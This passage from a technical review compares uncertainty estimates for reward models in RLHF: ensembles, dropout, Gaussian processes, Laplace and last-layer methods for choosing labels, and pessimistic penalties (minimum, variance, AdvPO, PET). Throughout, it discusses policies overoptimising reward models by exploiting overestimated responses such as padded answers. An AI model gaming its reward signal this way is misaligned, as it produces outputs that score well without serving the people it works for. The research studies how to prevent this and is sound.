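| Kitchen, complete | 105.0 | 48.5 | 158.8 | 65.4 | 79.6 |
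| Average | 97.5 | 71.9 | 102.3 | 69.4 | 87.1 |

With dropout, selecting queries by disagreement did worse than selecting them at random on four of the five tasks, and selecting them by information gain did worse on all five. Shin and colleagues also ran 11 tasks on which a constant reward does nearly as well as the true one. Across all 16 tasks, ensemble disagreement beat dropout disagreement on 13, and random queries beat dropout disagreement on 11.

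The 11 extra tasks are weak evidence about rewards, though. With the reference scores from the constant-reward test, a constant reward would get about 104 on the Hopper recordings mentioned above, while the best of the five learned rewards got 94. The constant reward also doesn't require asking the expert anything.

Ensemble disagreement outperformed random queries on four of the five selected tasks in Shin and colleagues' results, although they write in their closing discussion that it did so on all five. On the motorway merge, ensemble disagreement scored 89.0 and random queries scored 110.1, and they name random queries as the best method for that task.

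Three seeds are also very few. An appendix repeats the comparison with the interquartile mean, which here gives two thirds of the weight to the middle seed. In the medium maze, ensemble disagreement's lead over random queries shrinks from 14.8 points to 0.8. In the kitchen, the score for dropout with information gain rises from 65 to 126. On this measure ensemble disagreement beats random queries in all 15 tasks the appendix covers (the motorway merge is missing), but by less than 2.5 points in eight of them, so the results are better evidence that it beats random queries than of how much it beats them by.

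Whether an ensemble or dropout yields the better policy also depends on how the policy learns. The results so far come from advantage-weighted regression, which imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to high reward. With conservative Q-learning, another offline algorithm, ensemble disagreement dropped to 54.8 in the small maze, while dropout disagreement scored 102.3. In the medium maze, ensemble disagreement scored 33.1, dropout disagreement 1.6, and the ensemble with information gain 115.4. Shin and colleagues conclude that dropout tends to work better than an ensemble with this algorithm, but they don't establish why.

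The predictors' accuracy did not show which policies were good. After ten rounds in the medium maze, the dropout predictor that chose queries by disagreement ranked 79.5 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, and its policy scored 52.6. The ensemble that chose queries the same way ranked 78.3 per cent correctly, and its policy scored 86.4. The predictor with random queries ranked 68.6 per cent correctly, and its policy scored 71.6. On the motorway merge, random queries gave the least accurate predictor and the best policy.

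A weakness of the design is that the ensemble differs from dropout in two ways at once. It chooses different questions, and it learns from the answers with seven networks instead of one. Training the ensemble on the questions that dropout chose would separate the two effects. Bad questions are a plausible part of the explanation because, as the robot-arm example showed, the spread from last-layer dropout doesn't depend on how many labels support a weight. The questions dropout picks therefore may not concern anything the predictor has yet to learn.

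When real people supplied the labels, ensemble disagreement did no better than random selection. Six participants each compared 100 random pairs of segments from the medium maze, and each method then picked 15 of those answers for training. Averaged over participants, the policies scored 119.8 with random selection, 117.3 with ensemble disagreement and 105.8 with dropout disagreement, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. When the experimenters pooled all 600 answers, random selection and ensemble disagreement scored almost the same, at 122.5 and 122.6. Shin and colleagues suspect that a pool of 100 is too small for selection to matter, since the methods could choose from a much larger set of pairs in the main experiments. However, dropout disagreement did worse than random selection with the same small pool.

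### Gaussian processes and fifteen questions

With so few labels, an exact or nearly exact posterior is practical to compute, and Bıyık and colleagues used one. They modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, chose questions by information gain, and compared this method with two baselines, neither of which was an ensemble. One was the same Gaussian process with random questions, and the other was a linear reward with questions chosen by information gain.

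Two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot that tosses a capsule into a basket, tested how well each predictor anticipated a simulated person's answers, with up to 200 questions and five repetitions. The Gaussian process learned faster from chosen questions than from random ones. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster at first, but the Gaussian process caught up. When the true reward was quadratic, the linear model's results varied widely from run to run.

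The advantage of chosen questions over random ones depends on the test set. Most of the recorded episodes were dull, such as a car drifting slightly forwards and backwards, so Bıyık and colleagues tested on a selection spread evenly over the range of possible behaviour. They note that on a much larger selection, made up mostly of dull episodes, random questions would look as good or better. A policy quickly moves away from dull behaviour as it is optimised, so the evenly spread selection is probably the fairer test for policy training.

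The simulations tested only prediction, but a user study also tested the resulting behaviour. Ten people taught a robot to play mini-golf by comparing shots. Each person secretly assigned scores to eight targets and answered 15 questions from each method, plus five random questions for testing. For each learned reward, the robot then played the shot with the highest predicted reward, and the person rated it from 1 to 9.

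| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The Gaussian process with chosen questions was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. In the other two rows, the predictors were equally accurate, but the linear one produced worse shots. With standard errors of about 0.7 on each rating, that gap is suggestive at best, but it has a simple cause. A linear reward is always highest at an extreme of speed and angle, so the robot hits as hard and as far to one side as the reward allows, even when the person's favourite target lies in the middle. Here the robot acted on the same kind of runaway prediction as the one at (5, 0) in the robot-arm example.

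### Questions that tell policies apart

The acquisition functions so far are all designed to improve the predictor everywhere, even where no sensible policy would go. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose questions by their effect on the policy. Their opening example is a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The map has a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot has only four moves. Two routes might be best, and both pick up the cherry and miss the pear. The choice between them depends only on the apple and the corn, so two questions are enough.

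The method, called IDRL, works in four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and train a policy for each. These are the candidates that might be optimal.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in expected return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference.
4. Update the posterior and start again.

If the predictor is a Gaussian process and the expert gives numerical ratings, the third step means picking the question that leaves the smallest variance in the difference between the routes' rewards. Suppose that one route takes the apple and the other takes the corn. Each food's reward has an independent variance of 1, and answers contain no noise. The difference between the routes' rewards then has a variance of 2. Asking about the apple reduces it to 1, while asking about the cherry leaves it at 2. A rule that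 uses only the uncertainty of each reward would rank the two questions equally.

Lindner and colleagues tested this in a simulated corridor, where a swimming or four-legged robot had to move to a goal and stop there. A simulated expert rated 20 short clips. The table shows the resulting policy's regret, which is how far its return fell below that of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Rule for choosing clips | Regret, swimmer | Regret, four-legged robot |
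|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates trained once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates retrained for every question | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Expected improvement selects clips likely to beat the best rating so far. Neither this rule nor information gain about the reward produced better policies than random clips. Both used the same Gaussian process as IDRL and so had equally good uncertainty estimates, but they used those estimates to choose different clips. IDRL first queried clips near the start of the corridor, where the early policies spent their time, and moved along it as the policies improved, while the other rules spread their queries over its whole length.

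In three smaller test environments, IDRL's reward predictor usually had a larger squared error over all states than the others, because it had ignored the states that didn't affect the choice of policy. IDRL produced better policies but took about 40 hours per run, compared with two or three for the simpler rules. In a driving simulation, its advantage over plain information gain was small.

For larger problems, Lindner and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and a Laplace approximation on its last layer. They trained policies for eight standard simulated robots, with 1,400 comparisons each and five seeds. Here the clips available for labelling came from the current policy and rival candidate policies, so the labels covered new behaviour as the policies changed, which is impossible with a fixed set of recordings. IDRL learned good policies faster on average. It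 clearly helped on Hopper, made little difference on a walking robot, and did worse than random questions on HalfCheetah, the one task on which Lindner and colleagues had tuned its settings. It sometimes did better without the clips from rival policies, so part of the effect came from which clips were available and not from the rule for choosing among them.

None of these robotics studies compares a Gaussian process with an ensemble by policy return on the same labels. Shin and colleagues did not test a Gaussian process, and Bıyık and colleagues did not test an ensemble. Lindner and colleagues modelled their larger experiments on the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, but replaced its ensemble with a single network with a Laplace approximation because this made the information gain easier to compute. The studies therefore offer only indirect evidence for ranking the two methods. Ensembles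 beat dropout under one learning algorithm, and Gaussian processes worked well on problems with few, well-chosen features.

### Text decisions in which actions bring the labels

In some applications, the policy's own actions determine which rewards it observes, so nobody chooses separately which episodes to label. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues, 2024) studies a moderator that decides whether to publish online comments. Publishing a harmless comment gives a reward of 1, and publishing a toxic one gives −0.5. Holding back any comment gives 0.5. Publishing therefore has the higher expected reward when the probability of toxicity is below one third.

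A greedy moderator, which always takes the action with the higher predicted reward, can get stuck. If it wrongly predicts that a certain kind of comment is toxic, it stops publishing such comments, and the constant reward of 0.5 for withholding them gives it no evidence of the mistake. Thompson sampling avoids this by drawing one set of weights from the approximate posterior for each comment and choosing the action with the higher predicted reward under those weights. If the predicted reward of publishing is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the greedy moderator never publishes, while Thompson sampling publishes 31 per cent of the time and learns from the result.

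Felicioni and colleagues compared four sources of uncertainty on four datasets of comments, tweets and film reviews, using GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They averaged the results over 20 runs, each with 100 steps of 32 texts.

| Source of uncertainty | Regret compared with the greedy rule |
|---|---|
| Laplace, last layer with full covariance | Lower on all four datasets, and the lowest of all methods |
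| Epinet | Lower on all four, slightly behind the last-layer Laplace |
| Laplace, all layers with diagonal covariance | Lower on three, about equal on film reviews |
| Dropout | Lower on two, about equal on two |

An epinet is a small extra network that receives the language model's features together with a random vector. Different random vectors produce different predicted rewards, and the spread of these predictions is used as the measure of uncertainty. Part of the epinet has fixed random weights, much like the fixed random networks that Osband and colleagues add to their ensembles.

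A full covariance for one layer did better than a diagonal one for the whole network. The diagonal version discards the correlations between weights, and its tuning may also have hurt it, because all settings came from the toxic-comment data. Dropout was at a disadvantage too, because Felicioni and colleagues kept the rate of 0.1 from GPT-2's original training to match how the model had learned. They say that tuning the rate might help. They repeated the comparison on one dataset with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, and the last-layer Laplace approximation again had the lowest regret.

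Felicioni and colleagues left ensembles out of the comparison because they thought training a language model several times would take too much compute. That reason applies to an ensemble of full copies, but an ensemble of small heads on one shared model, such as the 20 heads in *RewardUQ*, would have needed little extra compute.

### Pairs of responses for language models

For a chat model, the annotator compares two responses to a prompt, and the system can choose which two of many to show. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla and colleagues used double Thompson sampling, which draws two sets of weights from the approximate posterior, picks the best response according to each, and asks the annotator which is better. If the draws mostly agree, the annotator sees two strong candidates, and if they don't, the answer helps decide between the draws. The uncertainty came from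 an epistemic neural network, which is any network that takes a random index as an extra input, including epinets and ensembles. This combination reached high performance with far fewer comparisons than passive collection and did best of the strategies they tried.

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) applies the idea to fully online training, in which the language model keeps learning as comparisons arrive. It combines Thompson sampling and an epistemic reward model with a search guided by the current policy and a mixed form of preference learning, and reports positive results. Because all four contribute, the results don't measure how much the uncertainty estimate helps on its own.

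The most recent large comparison suggests that uncertainty may be the wrong criterion for choosing what to label. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open-weight models from 12 families answer each prompt. An ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model predicted a reward and an uncertainty interval for every response, a rule picked two of the responses, and a large language model judged which was better. They compared nine rules, five of which use the ensemble's predictions, under the same conditions.

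Two of the five make the contrast clear. InfoMax picks the pair for which the preference probability has the widest range, and DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest upper bound on that probability. Suppose the predictor gives three responses these rewards:

- A: 3, with an interval from 2.5 to 3.5
- B: 0, with an interval from −2 to 2
- C: −2, with an interval from −2.5 to −1.5

The probability that B beats C lies between σ(−2 + 1.5) = 0.38 and σ(2 + 2.5) = 0.99, the widest range of any pair, so InfoMax selects B and C for labeling. The probability that A beats C lies between 0.982 and 0.998. That upper bound is the highest of any pair, so DeltaUCB selects A and C, although the predicted outcome is already almost certain.

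DeltaUCB was nevertheless one of the two best rules. The other was a variant of Thompson sampling that pairs the best response under one draw with the worst under another. Melikidze and colleagues introduced both, following earlier evidence that language models learn more from a large difference in quality within a pair than from the absolute quality of the responses. On average over four sets of prompts, both rules produced better reward models and better language models than InfoMax and double Thompson sampling did. With either rule, models trained on as little as one sixth of the annotated data matched or exceeded the results of the usual fixed selection methods.

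Part of that efficiency comes from each active rule needing only one comparison per prompt. The original UltraFeedback method has a judge score four responses to every prompt, and a rule that takes the best and worst of all candidates needs 30 scores. Another method needs no judgements, because it pairs a response from a model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion and assumes the larger model's response is better. In the experiments this worked for DPO but not for other uses, such as training reward models.

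The policies in the main comparison were trained with DPO directly on the judged pairs. The ensemble's predicted rewards were used to choose which pairs went to the judge, but not to reward the policies, so overestimating a response could waste a comparison without teaching the policy to produce similar responses. All five active rules used the same kind of ensemble. Melikidze and colleagues designed their software to allow other uncertainty methods in its place, so it would be straightforward to run the nine rules with dropout or a Laplace head and compare the resulting policies.

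## Lowering uncertain rewards during policy optimisation

Better-chosen labels make a reward predictor more accurate, but some overestimates remain, and optimisation favours the responses that receive them. An engineer can use the uncertainty again during best-of-n or PPO by subtracting it from the predicted reward. A response then needs a high score that the plausible reward predictors agree on. In most experiments, this produced better policies than a single reward model did, although much of the gain came from averaging several predictors rather than from the subtraction.

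### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste and colleagues compared three rules that turn the scores of K ensemble members into one reward:

- **Mean:** the average of the K scores.
- **Minimum:** the lowest of the K scores. They call this worst-case optimisation.
- **Variance penalty:** the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores. They call this uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

Suppose ten ensemble members score a padded answer. Eight give it 3 and two give it −1, while all ten give 1.5 to a plain rival answer. The variance of the padded answer's scores is 2.56, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers its reward by 1.28 points.

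| Rule | Padded answer | Rival | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2 | 1.5 | Padded answer |
| Minimum | −1 | 1.5 | Rival |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.5 | Rival |

When the reward is the mean of the ensemble's scores, one member's overestimate can give a poor response a high reward if it is large enough. Using the minimum score prevents this as long as at least one member does not overestimate the response, but it also gives low rewards to good responses that one member underrates. The minimum has no setting to tune, but it becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.9 below it.

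The variance penalty replaces u with u² in r − λu, so a response with twice the disagreement loses four times as much. None of the rules helps if all ten members give the padded answer a 3, because the variance is then zero and the minimum is 3. Eisenstein and colleagues documented such shared errors.

### One formula for the three rules

Coste and colleagues took these rules from earlier work on optimisation and reinforcement learning, without a principle for choosing between them. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived all three from a single formula. Their paper contains no experiments.

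They imagine an adversary who may change how much weight each member's score gets. The adversary wants the weighted average to be as low as possible but pays a price b for each nat of KL divergence between the new weights Q and the original weights p. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + b × KL(Q from p) }

The best choice for the adversary multiplies each member's weight by exp(−r/b) and rescales the weights to sum to one. Putting those weights back into the total gives

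cautious reward = −b log E[exp(−r/b)]

where E is the average over the ensemble with its original weights. For the padded answer at b = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two low members from 20 to 93 per cent. The weighted average falls to −0.73, the price of the change is 1.27, and the cautious reward is their sum, 0.54.

A very large b makes any change of weights too expensive, so the result is the mean. As b approaches zero, changes cost nothing, all the weight moves to the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/b:

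mean − variance/(2b) + (third central moment)/(6b²) − …

If the scores are normally distributed, everything after the variance term is zero, and the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b) is exact. For other distributions it is an approximation, and the padded answer shows how it can fail:

| b | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2b) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
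| 0.2 | −0.68 | −4.20 |

At b = 0.2 the approximation falls to −4.2, although no member scored the answer below −1. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. At b = 2 the approximation is too high, leaving the padded answer above the rival's 1.5 when the exact formula puts it below. This happens because the variance doesn't capture that the disagreement consists of a few very low scores. Including the third-moment term, which measures this lopsidedness, lowers the value to 1.30.

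Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default, because small ensembles estimate the higher terms poorly. They also propose setting b equal to the KL coefficient β of policy training, which would fix λ at 1/(2β) and remove the need to tune it. The resulting penalty would be much harsher than those engineers have used. Coste and colleagues combined λ = 0.5 with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50. At that value, the padded answer would lose 128 points. Hahami and colleagues concede that b and β need not be equal and suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for miscalibrated uncertainty. If the formula fixed λ, errors in the size of u would pass directly into the reward, so calibration would matter far more than it does when an engineer tunes λ.

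Averaging over the uncertain reward in a standard Bayesian treatment of policy training gives an optimistic counterpart, +b log E[exp(r/b)]. At b = 1, this scores the padded answer at 2.78, above its mean of 2.2. A posterior over rewards is therefore not enough to make a policy cautious. The caution comes from assuming an adversary, which is reasonable when an optimiser is searching for errors.

### How much the deduction adds to averaging

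Coste and colleagues tested the rules in the gold-reward design, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five members of the same size, either 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The members were trained on the same comparisons, covering up to 46,000 prompts, and differed only in their random seeds. These models were small even in 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest as the first controlled test of the rules.

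In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter models, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) ended with a gold reward about 30 per cent higher than the average single model's when the labels were clean, and about 75 per cent higher when a quarter of the labels were flipped. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500 in either case, but the mean overoptimised with the flipped labels.

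The final policies differed less than this suggests. Coste and colleagues also counted how often each policy's response had a higher gold score than the response of a policy optimised against a single reward model. With the 44-million-parameter models and noisy labels, the best-of-n win rates were 57.8 per cent for the mean, 58.3 for the minimum and 58.2 for the variance penalty, with standard deviations of about one point. The table gives the rates for the smallest and largest reward models, also with noisy labels.

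| Reward models | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging accounts for most of the advantage over a single model, and the penalty adds 1.5 to 3.6 points. In PPO, the mean of the smallest models was hardly better than a single model, while the penalty added about eight points. The size of that gain is uncertain because the standard deviations for PPO are 3.2 to 3.7 points. A plausible explanation for the gain is that PPO can move the policy to responses it would almost never have written originally, where the ensemble members' predictions can differ more, whereas best-of-n only chooses among responses that the original policy writes.

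Measurements of ensemble disagreement during PPO support this explanation. With noisy labels, the variance among the members' rewards grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean reward, but only by about 20 per cent when the objective included a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean evidently moved towards responses on which the members disagreed.

In PPO without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and its policy ended with a clearly lower gold reward. The ensemble with the small KL penalty also remained stable when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

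Most reasonable values of λ worked. An ensemble of four did nearly as well as one of five, but an ensemble of three did noticeably worse. Validation loss did not predict which single reward models would lead to overoptimisation, since the model with the highest loss did not, while others with lower losses did.

A response with a high gold reward could also be wrong. When Coste and colleagues asked the PPO policies for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single model kept repeating that Seattle–Tacoma was a major hub. The policy with the variance penalty avoided this repetition but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

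Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found weaker support for the deduction in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*. They used three-member ensembles built on the language model Llama-7B and had GPT-4 compare the responses with those of an older model. Ensembles beat single reward models throughout, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean did about as well as using the mean alone. Their best-of-n runs stopped at n = 200, or 4.3 nats, compared with 8.4 nats for Coste and colleagues, so the optimisation may have been too mild for the deduction to matter.

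Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, repeated the comparison of the three rules on a larger scale, with reward models of 8 billion parameters and a policy of 3 billion trained with PPO. GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's responses against those of GPT-4o. The table gives each reward's accuracy and NLL on RewardBench, the training step at which the policy's win rate peaked, and the win rate at that peak. The policy's win rate started at 14.6 per cent.

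| Reward | Accuracy | NLL | Peak at step | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 82.9% | 0.492 | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 84.8% | 0.466 | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble of five, minimum | 82.4% | 0.494 | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble of five, variance penalty | 84.0% | 0.479 | 896 | 47.8% |
| One model with several heads | 81.4% | 0.555 | 832 | 40.7% |

All the ensembles postponed the decline, but only the minimum reached a higher peak than the single model. It did so by only 1.2 points, although it was less accurate than the single model. The mean had the best accuracy and NLL of these rewards, but its policy peaked below that of the single model.

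These results are not a fair test of the variance penalty at its best, because Sun and colleagues kept λ at 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues used, and the right value depends on the scale of the reward models' scores. If the new models' scores were more spread out or more compressed, the same λ would give a much stronger or weaker penalty.

### Cheaper ensembles

Memory is a practical obstacle to these rules, because PPO has to keep every reward model loaded throughout training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared three separate models with two designs that use less memory. In the first, the ensemble members jointly train one shared transformer, and each has its own linear output layer. The second also gives each member its own low-rank adapter.

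In best-of-n, the adapters matched the separate models, and both did better than the shared transformer. In PPO, the adapters did best, but the separate models did not fit into memory. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, the policy trained with adapters scored 4.35 out of 10 and the one trained with a shared transformer scored 4.20. The standard errors are 0.12 and 0.10, so this difference could be due to chance.

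Adapters performed poorly when added directly to a language model that had never learned to predict rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues got them to work by first training the whole language model on one set of comparisons and then training the adapters on another. This agrees with the finding in *RewardUQ* that the performance of small additions to a language model depends on how well the model's features already suit reward prediction.

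### Laplace uncertainty and the averaged ensemble

A Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty from a single reward model, so it doesn't require several. Yang and colleagues tested this in best-of-n under conditions close to those of Coste and colleagues, with the same policy size, gold model size and largest n. Their reward model was small, with 70 million parameters and low-rank adapters. They subtracted k times either the standard deviation or the variance from the predicted reward, with k at 1, 3, 5 and 10.

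The single reward model without a deduction overoptimised at large n. Subtracting the Laplace uncertainty gave considerably better gold rewards. The average deduction also grew with n, as expected if selection favours responses whose scores are uncertain. An ensemble without a deduction also did much better than the single model without one, and an ensemble whose members each had their own Laplace uncertainty did better still. Yang and colleagues plotted the single Laplace model and the plain ensemble in separate charts and did not rank them against each other.

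The experiment is the most direct comparison of Laplace approximations with ensembles by policy outcome, but it doesn't compare their uncertainty estimates. The plain ensemble used only its members' mean score. The combined method also ignores disagreement between members, because it subtracts only the uncertainty from each member's own Laplace approximation. If every member in the ten-member example has a Laplace variance of 1 for both answers, the variance of the average is 0.1 for both. With k = 1, the padded answer then gets 2.1 and the rival gets 1.4, so the padded answer still wins, even though two members scored it −1. The results therefore show that a Laplace deduction improves on one model and on an average of several, but not that it works better than a deduction for disagreement.

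Deductions based on the variance and on the standard deviation performed similarly, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance at small n. When Yang and colleagues raised k further, up to 30, the standard-deviation version deteriorated more. This may be because the same k gives deductions of different sizes. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and k = 10, a response loses 5 points under the standard-deviation version and 2.5 under the variance version.

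Yang and colleagues state in their conclusion that the method also achieves the highest gold reward in RLHF without a KL penalty, but their paper contains no results from such training. Its evidence is limited to best-of-n.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

For larger reward models, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used an uncertainty that needs only the final embedding z of each response:

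u = c √(zᵀM⁻¹z), with M = Σ zzᵀ + λ₀I

The sum runs over all responses in the labelled comparisons, and c sets the width of the interval. This is nearly the formula for a linear head with a Laplace approximation, but M is built from whole responses instead of the differences within pairs. If both responses in every labelled pair are polite, the comparisons give no information about the value of politeness, but politeness is still well covered in M, so u is small. The formula measures how unfamiliar a response is, which only partly indicates how little the labels reveal about its reward.

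A theorem in the paper bounds the error of the reward by u plus a constant, assuming the network is infinitely wide. To test u on real networks, Zhang, Ton and colleagues ran a gold-reward experiment with a policy and a reward model of 7 billion parameters each and a gold model of 13 billion. They used two datasets, Anthropic HH (conversations with an assistant) and TL;DR (Reddit summaries). At regular intervals during PPO, they compared u with the gap between predicted and gold reward.

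The last-layer uncertainty rose along with this gap on both datasets. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, chosen to have roughly the same total size, followed the gap less closely. On the summaries, its disagreement did not rise steadily as the gap widened, and five members did no better than three. Zhang, Ton and colleagues suspect that these models were too small to learn the preferences well. The comparison is therefore fair for an engineer with a fixed memory budget, but it provides little evidence about whether last-layer uncertainty is better than disagreement between models of equal quality.

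GPT-4 and human annotators then compared, in pairs, responses from policies trained on human preference data. Subtracting the last-layer uncertainty from each response's reward beat ordinary PPO by 33.5 to 27.0 per cent on conversations, with the rest tied, and by 50 to 30 per cent on summaries. It beat subtracting the 3-billion-parameter ensemble's uncertainty by 39.5 to 31.0 per cent on conversations and by 64 to 26 per cent on summaries. The percentages for conversations are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons. If so, the lead over ordinary PPO on conversations is 67 wins to 54 losses, which could easily be chance.

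### A reward model with its own spread

Sun and colleagues proposed a reward model that outputs two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation s. Both come from one network, so the cost is close to that of an ordinary reward model. The predicted probability that response A is preferred to B averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the possible rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = average of σ(z), where z is normal with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B²

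If the mean rewards of two responses are two points apart and have no spread, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred is 0.88. A combined standard deviation of 2 lowers this to about 0.78. The wider spread lowers the likelihood when the label agrees with the prediction and raises it when the label disagrees, so training narrows the spread for comparisons the model gets right and widens it for those it gets wrong.

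Sun and colleagues measure a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other recent responses. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions, 0.61 when the means are two standard deviations apart, and 0.01 when they are six apart. In PPO, they subtract ten times the average overlap from the reward, rather than subtracting s itself.

This rule can widen the lead of a response whose reward is already unusually high. Suppose that all recent responses have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Another response with the same mean and standard deviation overlaps with them completely and loses 10 points. A padded answer with a mean of 6 and the same standard deviation loses only 0.1, so its lead grows from 6 points to almost 16. Even with a standard deviation of 5, the padded answer would lose only 4.4 points. The formula treats a response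 as certain when its reward stands out from the rest, but exploited errors typically stand out too.

The policy's win rate nevertheless peaked at 54.7 per cent after 960 steps, compared with 49.1 per cent after 640 for the single model and 50.3 per cent for the best ensemble. The reward model's accuracy and NLL (84.2 per cent and 0.468) were slightly worse than the ensemble mean's. With no deduction, the policy behaved much like one trained on an ordinary reward model, and a deduction of 50 times the overlap prevented it from learning a stable strategy. Subtracting s instead of the overlap gave a worse policy. Given the example above, the usual account of pessimism may not explain the deduction's effect.

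Sun and colleagues also tested the uncertainty estimates directly. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, the overlap rose until half were reversed and then fell, as label noise does. The disagreement of a five-member ensemble showed no such pattern. This may not be a fault, because disagreement is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty and label noise is aleatoric. On unfamiliar material, such as mathematics, legal questions and texts in Chinese and Japanese, the overlap was higher than on ordinary chat, while the ensemble's disagreement stayed about the same. For this comparison, however, they averaged the overlap within each dataset, so a high value means that the model gave most responses in that dataset similar rewards.

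### Pessimism about the whole policy

A deduction for each response assumes the worst about every response separately, even if no single error in the reward model could make all of them worse than predicted. Zhang, Ton and colleagues proposed a less severe alternative called AdvPO. It looks for the single set of output weights, among those that the data leave plausible, that makes the policy as a whole look worst in comparison with a set of reference responses. This search has an exact solution, and the deduction from the policy's average reward is

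c √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where g is the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of the reference responses.

For example, suppose half of the policy's responses are more formal than the references, half are less formal by the same amount, and the labels contain no information about formality. Every response's reward is then uncertain, so a deduction for each response's uncertainty would lower all the rewards. But an error in the weight for formality makes the rewards too high for one half and too low for the other by the same amount, so the policy's average reward is unaffected. The two halves also cancel in g, so AdvPO deducts nothing.

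In the gold-reward experiment, ordinary PPO overoptimised on both datasets, while AdvPO stayed closer to the starting policy and kept a high gold reward. In the tests with human preferences, AdvPO beat every alternative. The table gives its wins minus its losses in percentage points.

| Opponent of AdvPO | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 11.0 | 57 |
| PPO with reference responses | 10.5 | 16 |
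| Deduction per response, last layer | 11.5 | 37 |
| Deduction per response, three 3-billion-parameter models | 12.5 | 57 |
| Deduction per response, five adapters | 46.5 | 68 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 6.0 | 57 |

On summaries, most of AdvPO's lead over ordinary PPO seems to come from the reference responses. The lead shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO can use them too, and AdvPO with references beats AdvPO without them by 57 points. The 16-point lead is therefore the better estimate of how much accounting for uncertainty contributed. Zhang, Ton and colleagues attribute the references' smaller effect on conversations to their uneven quality.

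The adapter ensemble did far worse here than in the experiments of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, where adapters were the best option for PPO. The two studies prepared their adapters differently, and the extra stage of full training that Zhang, Chen and colleagues found necessary could explain some of the gap.

Pessimism can also go into the reward model before policy training begins. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this without estimating any uncertainty. Their method, called PET, has three stages:

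1. Train a reward model on the comparisons in the usual way.
2. Draw several responses to each prompt and find the one that the reward model scores highest. Adjust the model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response, while keeping the loss on the labelled comparisons low. Repeat this with the updated model.
3. Train the policy on the finished reward model, without a KL penalty.

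In the second stage, the model minimises

(average reward of its own best-of-n responses − average reward of the reference responses) + β × (loss on the comparisons)

A smaller β makes the model more pessimistic. If the labelled pairs provide no evidence about padded answers, the model can lower their scores without increasing its loss on the comparisons. But if the labels consistently favour longer answers, lowering the scores of padded ones increases that loss, and some of the overestimate will probably remain. PET therefore removes the overestimates that the labels do not support, which is also the purpose of an uncertainty deduction.

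Best-of-n sampling makes this adversarial training manageable. Normally the policy would need retraining after every change to the reward model, and the two can fail to converge. A best-of-n policy updates automatically because it selects the sampled response with the highest score under the current reward model, and no other selection rule could achieve a higher score.

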